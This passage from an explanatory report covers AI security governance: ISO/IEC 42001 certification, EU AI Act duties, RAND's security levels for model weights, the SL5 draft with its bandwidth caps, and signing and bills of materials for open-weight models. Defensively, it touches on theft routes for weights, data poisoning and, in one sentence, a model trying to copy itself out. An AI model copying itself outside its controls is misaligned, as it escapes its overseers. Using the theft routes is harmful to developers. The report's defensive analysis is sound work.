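Google's map lists other measures against poisoning, such as a data inventory and limits on who can change the data, that may fill some of the gaps in this one control. These measures also matter because cleaning can fail. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A log of the cleaning software's runs would show an auditor that Google had searched for poisoned data, but not that the data was clean.

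A mapping can be more exact than a table of this kind. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, lists poisoning as a threat in its *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification*. For one requirement on AI datasets, it cites the fifth bullet of the advice on training data poisoning in a 2023 list by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, so an assessor can check whether the bullet matches the requirement. HITRUST also tells the assessor what to examine, beginning with the company's policies.

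### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Cloud providers advertise certificates for only one document in the table, ISO/IEC 42001. To get certified, a company that sells a tutoring chatbot would first decide which products and teams its management system will cover. It would then assess the risks and, for any system that could seriously affect people, the impact on them.

Next the company writes a statement of applicability, in which it justifies its choices from the annex's 38 controls, as companies do for ISO/IEC 27001. If it uses another developer's model and trains nothing itself, it might leave out the control on acquiring data for AI development. That reason would no longer hold if it started training the model on pupils' essays. Customers usually see only the certificate, so they have to ask for the statement to learn which controls the company left out.

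The certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and decides whether the company is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. For the control on the origin of data, the auditor reads the procedure in stage 1, then picks some datasets in stage 2 and asks to see their records, but does not have to check the data itself for poisoning.

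If a control is missing or the system fails seriously, the auditor records a major nonconformity, which the company must correct before it can be certified. The company remains responsible for the repair even if it uses AI to find the cause, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The guide also notes that technical experts may help auditors assess AI systems.

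A certificate typically lasts three years. A shorter surveillance audit each year looks at part of the system, including changes, complaints and earlier failures, and a full recertification audit follows at the end of the three years. AI developers release new models much more often than these audits take place. A new model doesn't need a new certificate if it is within the scope and the company follows its own release process, so a customer may be using a model that did not exist at the last audit.

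The bodies that audit and certify management systems must themselves follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles matters such as data quality and transparency. The British Standards Institution's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says specific competence rules are also needed because the market for these certificates is new. The contents list from ISO/IEC (2025) shows that the standard also covers conflicts of interest and the use of outside experts, and has a mandatory annex on audit time. Without a rule on audit time, a certifier could win customers by offering a quicker audit.

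ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, after several well-known AI companies had obtained certificates. Their auditors had the general rules to follow, but not the final rules for AI.

### What the certificates cover

Amazon announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Bedrock, which runs models from several developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; and two services that extract text, one from documents and one from speech. It did not cover SageMaker, which customers use to build and train their own models, so a company that trained a model there could not use the certificate as evidence of how Amazon managed that service.

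Microsoft announced certification of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in early 2025, and of Security Copilot and the models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue that July. Google holds a certificate covering Gemini products. Anthropic, a model developer, obtained one in January 2025.

A customer may need more than one of these certificates. If an office uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, and Anthropic's covers how Anthropic manages the development of its models. Neither covers the office's own decision to let the model draft letters about benefits. Companies can add services to a certificate or remove them at later audits, so the office should check the current certificate rather than the announcement.

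A certificate for one part of a provider may not cover another. Amazon runs a separate European Sovereign Cloud for customers with strict rules on where their data goes. That cloud's first set of ISO certificates covered seven standards, on subjects including security, privacy, service management and quality, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*. ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them, though a customer that had read about Amazon's AI certificate could easily assume it was.

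The Cloud Security Alliance gives a provisional Level 2 in its STAR programme to companies that publish an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment scored by the Alliance's software (Reavis, 2025, *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*). Unlike with an ordinary Level 2, the auditor has checked only the management system, and the company itself has answered the detailed questions about its controls. A buyer who sees "Level 2" should check whether it is provisional.

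### Whether a certificate shows compliance with the EU AI Act

Consultants and software vendors often publish tables that match clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to articles of the EU's AI Act. Dhiman argues that these tables tend to imply that one can largely replace the other, and calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law.

The Act classes AI systems that score loan applicants as high-risk. From December 2027, it will require the data behind each such system to meet legal criteria. An ISO auditor can confirm that a company selling such a system to banks has a process for setting and checking data quality. Even with a good process, the company could have trained the system on unsuitable data. It could also have left the system out of the certificate's scope.

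Risk ratings can also differ between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. Under the ISO standard, the company assesses the risk itself and may conclude that the scoring system poses little. The Act classes the system as high-risk because credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses. Dhiman recommends recording both results, so that a favourable internal assessment is not treated as a substitute for a legal duty.

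A standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies with the EU AI Act only if the European Commission requested the standard for that purpose and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have that status. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office signalled that the standard did not match the final Act in every respect, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

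European standards bodies have written another standard for the Act's quality management requirement. CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) treats an AI system as a product that must comply with the law when it goes on the market. "Quality" in this standard means meeting all the Act's requirements for providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives. The formal vote closed in June 2026, but the standard's catalogue entry still listed it as not harmonised, so it did not yet create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

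Even this standard would create a presumption only for the duty to have a quality management system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains that a high-risk system also has to meet requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and go through a conformity assessment before it is sold. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the separate draft standard for cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, has objective criteria for judging whether a safeguard against a threat such as data poisoning is adequate.

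An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show compliance with the Act, but it plausibly makes compliance easier. A certified company has already named people responsible for its AI systems, listed its risks and set up a way to correct failures, and an outside auditor has checked this. CEN's draft includes a table showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, and the law firm CMS expects that most organisations can adapt what they have instead of rebuilding it. Dhiman proposes keeping one set of controls and evidence for the ISO standard, the NIST framework and the Act, but has not yet measured how much duplicate work this saves.

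The certificate is also useful to a customer with no interest in EU law. A school choosing between two tutoring chatbots can't inspect either company. If one has a certificate that covers the chatbot, the school knows that someone independent has looked at how the company handles risks and complaints. The school would still need results from tests of the chatbot itself to know how often it gives wrong answers, or whether a pupil can trick it into revealing another pupil's essay.

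Certification of individual AI systems is at an earlier stage. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a draft guide for organisations that want to design certification schemes for these systems, and the public could comment on it until 3 November 2026.

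## Protecting frontier model weights: from research proposal to legal duty, 2024 to 2026

An agency chooses a cloud baseline according to the harm it would suffer itself. If someone steals the model behind its chatbot, most of the harm falls on the developer, which loses an expensive product, and on the public, which faces whatever the thief does with the model. The agency can therefore correctly rate its chatbot as moderate even if the model's weights are worth billions.

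The controls in SP 800-53 protect information in general, so they can cover model weights. Many contain blanks where an organisation names what it wants to protect, but the ordinary cloud baselines contained no instruction to name model weights there.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and the developer can't recall the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

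Weights are easier to guard than other secrets in one respect, because they fill terabytes and few people need to read them in full. A model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories ranging from cracked passwords and unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers, thought it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

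The researchers then used the experts' estimates to score each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company. If a class scores above 1 on a route, defences against that route belong in the level meant to stop that class. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for state attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals can leave those routes out.

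The result was five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
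| SL3 | Major criminal groups, and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but hampers copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

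Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator, while a program works on it.

SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks there. A company at SL2 may have good defences against outsiders but no reason to expect it could stop an employee from taking the weights.

RAND's SL3 includes SP 800-171, NIST's rules for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information, and its SL4 includes FedRAMP's old high baseline. But that baseline is only one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds. A mapping that treated a FedRAMP High certificate as equal to SL4 would omit most of the others, including limits on outgoing data and attempts by testers to steal the weights.

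The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that says it is at SL3 is giving its own judgement unless it names an assessor and the criteria used.

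### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. The requirements are designed to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

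The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It centres on two nested networks. The outer one has no connection to the internet or any other external network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building. They hold the machines that need direct access to the weights, and they run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the amount of data that can leave per second, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the thief.

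The effect of a cap is easy to calculate. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and the cap is 1 megabit per second:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

At about four bytes per token, the same connection carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving answers at 50 tokens a second each. A public chatbot serving a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in under three hours. A company could divide the service among many enclaves, each with a low bandwidth cap, but a thief who controlled enough of them could copy a different part of the weights from each.

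A cap therefore works best where the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. This dependence on size may partly explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, while others thought they were of little use and would disrupt it.

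The draft mainly covers models that a company uses internally to automate its AI research. Because it prohibits external connections, a cloud provider could not follow it and also sell the same model to customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states. If no one can secure such a link, a company that trains one model at several sites might have to carry encrypted disks between them. The draft also does not yet include measures designed specifically for a model that tries to copy itself to an outside system.

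RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework from model weights to the research ideas behind the models. It identifies 44 attack routes and proposes five levels for protecting these ideas, to be used alongside the levels for weights. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect ideas, because someone can reveal them in a brief conversation. RAND thinks many frontier developers may already follow the measures in the lower levels.

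### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to protect the models and the infrastructure that holds them. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's 2025 code of practice sets out one way to do this. Its signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure".

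The Code's third draft asked for at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text dropped that minimum. Each company instead writes its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and must take account of what the company's models can do. RAND also defines SL3 as protection against criminals and insiders, so part of the old minimum remains, but without RAND's list of measures. The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare itself with.

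The Code has a list of its own, and it is more specific about weights than any of the general AI standards. A company will:

- keep a secure register of every device and place where it stores unreleased weights
- control access to those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged one
- encrypt weights in storage and transit as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security
- use confidential computing "as appropriate"
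- check at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights
- limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface.

A company may replace a listed measure with another if it explains how the substitute achieves the same objective. The commitment ends once the company publishes or securely deletes the weights, and it does not apply to a model weaker than one that anyone can download.

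Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says EU regulators will treat adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act, which saves signatories work. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show compliance another way. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to a model or order a recall. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

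### California and the Pentagon

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but developers must follow the framework they publish. If a developer doesn't, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

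SB 53 gives some company policies legal force. If a developer publishes a framework limiting access to the weights to 50 employees, it may break the law by giving access to a 51st. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their controls accurately, but also to keep the descriptions vague, because a promise of "strong access controls" is harder to break than a limit of 50 people.

A company can use one document to address both California's and the EU's rules. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53. This built-in mapping lets a company see which sentences it must revise if either set of rules changes.

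The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The technology it covers includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)". Security must be "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering, and at the strictest level it must resemble the protection of national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. The framework is to draw on NIST's publications and extend the Pentagon's existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which already applies to its contractors.

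Contractors have to follow the new practices under Section 1513 only after the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. Before doing so, the Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework and required only an update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon could have met that requirement by describing unfinished work, and it did not have to publish the update.

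Two neighbouring sections are easy to confuse with this one. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI used within the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1532 restricts AI from certain countries, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A contractor could comply with Section 1532 and still fail to protect the weights of American models.

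### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise

The three largest cloud providers also develop models, and each published a frontier safety framework in 2025. The frameworks commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

Google's framework used RAND's scale, recommending security roughly at SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and at SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Microsoft's framework specified attackers instead of levels. It called for protecting high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which resembles the aim of SL3. For the most dangerous models, Microsoft expected to need physical limits on bandwidth but acknowledged that security practices still had to mature. Amazon promised measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights of any model that crossed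 one of its thresholds, but didn't commit to a RAND level.

Amazon's promise is the hardest to map because it does not specify an attacker against which an assessor could judge the measures. Google's is easier to place on RAND's scale, though assessors could still disagree about what "roughly at SL2" requires of any single measure. In all three cases, the stronger safeguards also depend on the company's own tests of what the model can do. If those tests underestimate a model, it may get too little security even though the company follows its framework.

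These frameworks mainly cover the companies' own models, so a developer that stores its weights in one of their clouds can't assume that the same commitments apply to those weights.

### Mapping a rule on copying weights

Suppose a developer has this internal rule: "Only approved people and programs may copy the weights, and only to approved machines." The developer wants to show how the rule corresponds to SP 800-53, because its customers and hosts already use that catalogue. The following table lists the nearest controls.

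| Control | What NIST requires | How it relates to the rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two people must authorise actions that the organisation selects | Intersects, if the organisation selects copying weights | Theft by another route, such as reading the memory |
| AC-4 | Enforce the organisation's policies on where information may flow | Close, if those policies cover weights | How much data may leave |
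| SC-7 | Monitor and control traffic at the system's boundaries | Intersects | Copies made within a boundary |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent exfiltration (the removal of information without permission) and test for it | Intersects | The method, and any limit on speed |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt information during transmission | Supports the rule only | Weights in use |
| PM-12 | Run an insider threat programme with a team to handle incidents | Supports the rule only | Staff of other companies |

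The first two matches depend on how the organisation fills in the blanks in the controls. A provider could require two people only for deleting a customer's account and still meet AC-3(2) in full, even if a single engineer can copy the weights. A useful mapping therefore cites the completed text of the control as well as its number.

NIST includes neither AC-3(2) nor SC-7(10) in its low, moderate or high baseline, and it treats PM-12 as an organisation-wide control. A scheme can add these controls, but a provider can meet NIST's high baseline without requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights.

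Read literally, SC-7(10) would be breached by any successful theft, but an assessor has to judge the safeguards before a theft happens. A company might use software that looks for personal records in outgoing traffic, test it with fake records and pass. The same software could miss weights that a thief had encrypted and sent in small pieces. Thiergart and colleagues close this gap with the hardware cap on outgoing data. The cap is also easier to test, because the assessor can send data out of the enclave as fast as possible and measure how much arrives.

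Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the rest of the machine may then be able to read them from memory. In the SL5 draft, the AI chip blocks the host machine's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access. Existing chips don't fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor, and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks.

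NIST's catalogue has a relevant control, SC-49, which calls for hardware to enforce the separation between "security domains" that the organisation defines. A developer could name the AI chip and the host machine as two such domains. SC-49 therefore helps to fill the gap left by the six controls above, but a mapper who searches only for "copy" or "exfiltration" would probably not find it.

**Insiders at the host.** A developer can run a good insider threat programme for its own employees and still have no authority over the technician who replaces disks in a rented data centre. The technician's employer may also run a programme, but one designed to protect customer records. The SL5 draft applies to anyone who enters the secure area. Only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

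The developer's rule has closer counterparts in the EU Code than in the NIST controls. The Code lists rate limits as one way to harden access to the weights, calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", restricts physical entry to the staff who need it, and includes contractors in background checks. But assessors have far more experience with SP 800-53, and the Code's "as appropriate" wording gives them little to test.

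To test the rule, an assessor could try to copy a file from an unapproved account, then from an approved account to an unapproved machine, and see whether anyone receives an alert. The assessor should also compare the register of copies with a search of the company's storage. RAND counts extra, less secure copies among its 38 attack routes, and a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot will not appear in the register.

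### When the weights sit in another company's cloud

Anthropic's Claude runs on cloud services including Amazon's Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, the models on Bedrock are in accounts that Amazon's team operates and that the model developers cannot enter. This protects customers, because Anthropic cannot read their questions there. It also means Anthropic cannot check for itself who at Amazon can access its weights.

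The EU's duty nevertheless falls on the company that provides the model. The Code requires the developer's register to cover stored weights "across all devices and locations", which includes those at a host. The developer must also describe its security measures to the EU's AI Office. SB 53's duties also fall on the developer. Under both sets of rules, the developer remains responsible when someone else owns the machines, so it needs evidence from the host and a contract that entitles it to that evidence.

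Section 1513 covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, so it can apply directly to a cloud provider, but only if the provider has an agreement with the Pentagon. The requirements are to suit each company's task. If a developer sells a model to the military and rents storage from a cloud provider that has no such agreement, the provider seems to fall outside the section, and the developer would have to pass the requirements on by contract.

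Some of the evidence already exists in the cloud host's SOC 2 report. A developer that rents machines to train a model is the host's customer, and its weights are customer data. The report therefore covers them in the same general way as a bank's records, if the developer uses services within the report's scope. The developer can inherit the controls on the host's building and staff accounts, but the report is unlikely to show whether anything limits how fast 2 terabytes of data can leave.

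It is sensible to divide responsibility for evidence between the host and the developer according to what each can observe. The host can show who may enter the building, which employees can administer the machines and what hardware the machines contain. The developer can show which copies of the weights it has authorised, who holds the encryption keys and which programs it has approved to use the weights. If the host can also decrypt the weights, the developer cannot prove from its key records that nobody else has read the weights.

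Hardware can provide some evidence that doesn't depend on either company's word. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a statement of its identity and the software it started with. A developer could send encrypted weights to a host, check the chip's statement, and release the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software. The developer then relies on the chip's manufacturer for this check instead of the host. The developer still needs the host's guards, because a valid signature does not rule out a physical attack on the chip.

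### What outsiders can check

Publishing exact defences would help attackers, so companies keep most of the evidence private. The public can read the frameworks that SB 53 requires, but companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, give a reason where possible, and keep the full version for five years.

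Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report describes the Security Goal, every security measure and how the measures meet the goal. It also includes any available reviews by outside security experts, as far as confidentiality allows.

The Code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and large AI companies are unlikely to describe their own security teams that way. The AI Office may therefore receive a company's complete account of its defences without any independent test of whether they work.

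An ordinary customer has to rely on signed statements from others. An assessor could examine the weights' defences in private and publish an opinion that lists the attackers considered, the sites covered and the dates of the tests, without describing the network. SOC 2 already works in a similar way, although its reports usually go to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The list of sites matters most when a model runs in several clouds, because a thief needs only one copy. An opinion that covers the developer's own data centre but leaves out a cloud host is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

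## Open-weight models in cloud catalogues, 2025 and 2026

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the security levels for keeping weights secret no longer apply. A cloud provider that offers the model still has to protect its customers' data. It also has to make sure that it is running the file the developer published and that the file is safe to open.

The large providers first faced this on a large scale in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the 20th. Nine days later, Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) announced R1's addition to a catalogue of over 1,800 models. Amazon followed the next day with an announcement, which BigDATAwire reprinted, that described DeepSeek's models as reportedly 90–95% cheaper than comparable ones.

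By December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights were on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time.

### Which clouds host which models

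Amazon offered DeepSeek-R1 in four ways within days, according to AWS News Feed (2025). For example, customers could rent machines and install the model on them, or import a customised copy into Bedrock. In March, Amazon added a fifth option, in which it runs the model and customers only send questions (AWS, *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025).

The catalogues then grew quickly:

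- **Amazon.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists models from Google, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI as well as Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team. The six in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) are all Chinese, among them DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.
- **Microsoft.** Its Foundry catalogue has Kimi K2.6 and, since July 2026, Kimi K3.
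- **Google.** Its Model Garden offers some open models as managed services and others for customers to deploy on machines they rent.
- **Databricks.** This data company hosts Kimi K3 next to closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Databricks advertises them all as "fully governed" by its gateway. A gateway can control who uses a model and record their questions, but it does not change what the model learned in training.

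Providers take much more responsibility for some of these models than for others. Microsoft's catalogue page *Kimi-K2.6* lists that model among those "Direct from Azure", which Microsoft manages under a single licence with "no third-party dependencies". Kimi K3 is in the same catalogue, but TechNode (2026) reported that another company, Fireworks AI, supplies the software and computing capacity that run it, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and governance. A customer that moves from K2.6 to K3 still logs in and pays through Microsoft, but its assessor now has to find out whether any audit report covers Fireworks.

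Google's documentation makes a similar distinction. Google tests the serving software it supplies and scans the model files of its featured partners. For models that it lists from Hugging Face, it relies on Hugging Face's own scans. Google blocks models that those scans mark as unsafe, but lets customers deploy models marked as suspicious after a warning.

Customers who want their own copy of a very large model have fewer options. Bedrock's import service limits text models to 200 GB of weights, according to *AWS Deployment Reference*, a guide on an Amazon staff website. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 takes up 4,892 GB, which is too large for any single machine on Amazon's EC2 rental service. None of the five flagship models in the guide can be imported, because the service does not support their designs.

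A managed model also has an end date. Amazon's documentation page *DeepSeek-R1* lists 30 March 2027 for that model on AWS. A company that installed R1 on rented machines can keep using it but has to maintain it itself. Newer licences may be less permissive than R1's. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

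### What replaces secrecy

Suppose a travel company wants to install K3.1 Pro on rented machines to answer customers' questions. Its engineers could download a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name. To avoid this, they need proof of who published the files and a check that nobody has changed them since.

The file format matters because some formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program opens the file. The safetensors format holds only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. IBM required safetensors when it let customers import R1 in early 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS, Microsoft Azure, IBM watsonx.ai add DeepSeek models via custom import*. A model in a safe format can still pose a risk if it needs program files from the same download, because those files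 can do anything other programs can.

The software that runs the model can also have flaws. Moonshot's self-hosting instructions include vLLM, a widely used open-source program. In 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in an optional component that let attackers run commands on the server. The travel company should therefore isolate the server so that it can reach only the data it needs and can't open connections to the internet.

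Filters around the model may not be on by default. The Stack reported that when Amazon first offered R1 through its Marketplace, the model worked with Amazon's filters only through a separate request. The customer's application had to send each question and answer to the filter, so any feature where a programmer left out that step was unfiltered.

A company may need to keep its fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model secret, even though anyone can download the original. If the travel company trains K3.1 Pro further on its customers' complaints, the new copy may be able to reproduce some of them, so the company has to protect the copy as it would the complaints. The original's test results may also not hold for the copy, as with a stolen model that someone has retrained.

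### How to sign a model

A digital signature lets the travel company check where its files came from. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a tool for signing models in April 2025. The process has six steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file, a short code that works as a fingerprint. Changing even one of the 2.8 trillion parameters gives a different hash.
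2. The developer lists all the file names and hashes in a manifest, so that nobody can add or remove a file unnoticed.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a secret key. It can also use Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account and records it in a public log.
4. The customer checks the signature against the developer's public key or account name. It should get these from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the files there could replace the key as well.
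5. The customer computes the hashes of its own files and compares them with the manifest.
6. The customer repeats the comparison whenever it loads the model, in case someone has altered the stored copy.

At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro fills 2.8 terabytes, so checking it in step 6 would take about 47 minutes on a machine that reads one gigabyte per second. Several machines can share the work.

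Providers often convert weights to less precise numbers to save memory. This changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The provider has to verify the original, record the conversion and sign the result itself. Its customers have to trust that it converted the right file. If the developer never signed the model, the provider's signature shows only that the files have not changed since the provider obtained them.

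A valid signature is also no evidence that a model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer's signature on the resulting model will still be valid.

### How to write a bill of materials for a model

Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name but had built it on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The two House committees have since proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of what a product contains and where it came from. Some AI control catalogues already include a control for this.

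For a product like Composer 2, the maker would:

1. identify the model by name, version and hash
2. identify its parent model in the same way, with the developer and licence, and continue back to a model that someone trained from scratch
3. list the data used in later training, including answers generated by other models
4. list the software that runs the model, with version numbers
5. record each conversion and each round of fine-tuning
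6. sign the list and issue a new one after every change.

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets. A buyer can search all its suppliers' lists for models from Moonshot or for a version of vLLM with a known flaw.

The list depends on the maker's honesty, but an assessor with access to the model can check part of it. Fine-tuning usually leaves most parameters close to their old values, so the assessor can compare the product's weights with those of public models. This comparison would not reveal distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, because the two models' weights need not be similar. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distill American models. A bill of materials that lists only parent models would omit distillation.

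### Who is responsible in three cases

The table below compares a closed model the travel company uses through a cloud provider, an open-weight model the provider runs, and the same open-weight model on machines the company rents. Each cell lists who is responsible, followed by the evidence the company's assessor could obtain.

| Control | Closed model as a service | Open-weight model run by the provider | Same model on rented machines |
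|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Developer and provider: an auditor's opinion, if it covers the weights | Nobody, because the weights are public | Nobody, because the weights are public |
| Proof of origin | Developer: the contract and the model's version number | Provider: its download record and the developer's signature, on request | Customer: the signature, which the assessor can verify |
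| Integrity of the files | Developer and provider: an auditor's opinion | Provider: records of hash checks and conversions, on request | Customer: hashes, which the assessor can recompute |
| Safe format and code | Developer and provider: seldom more than a written description | Provider: a description of its scans | Customer: the files, scan results and loading settings |
| Isolation of the server | Provider: a SOC 2 report or certification package | Provider, and any company that runs the model for it: reports from both | Provider for the hardware, customer for the rest: settings, and an attempt to connect to an outside address |
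| Filters | Developer and provider for built-in filters, customer for its own: test questions | Customer, using the provider's tools: settings, and logs that show each filter request | Customer: settings, and an attempt to reach the model without the filter |
| Fine-tuned copies | Provider for storage, customer for who may make and use them: access lists and training records | Provider for storage, customer for who may make and use them: access lists and training records | Customer: a search of its storage, with the parent and hash of each copy |
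| Tests of behaviour | Developer in general, customer for its own use: published results and the customer's tests | Customer, with any results from the developer or provider: tests of the hosted version | Customer: tests that anyone with the same files can repeat |

The travel company does the most work in the last case, but its assessor gets the best evidence by examining the files directly. In the middle column, the provider does much of the work, and the customer may have to negotiate for the records. A general SOC 2 report probably won't show whether anyone compared K3.1 Pro with the developer's manifest.

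### Rules that depend on origin or openness

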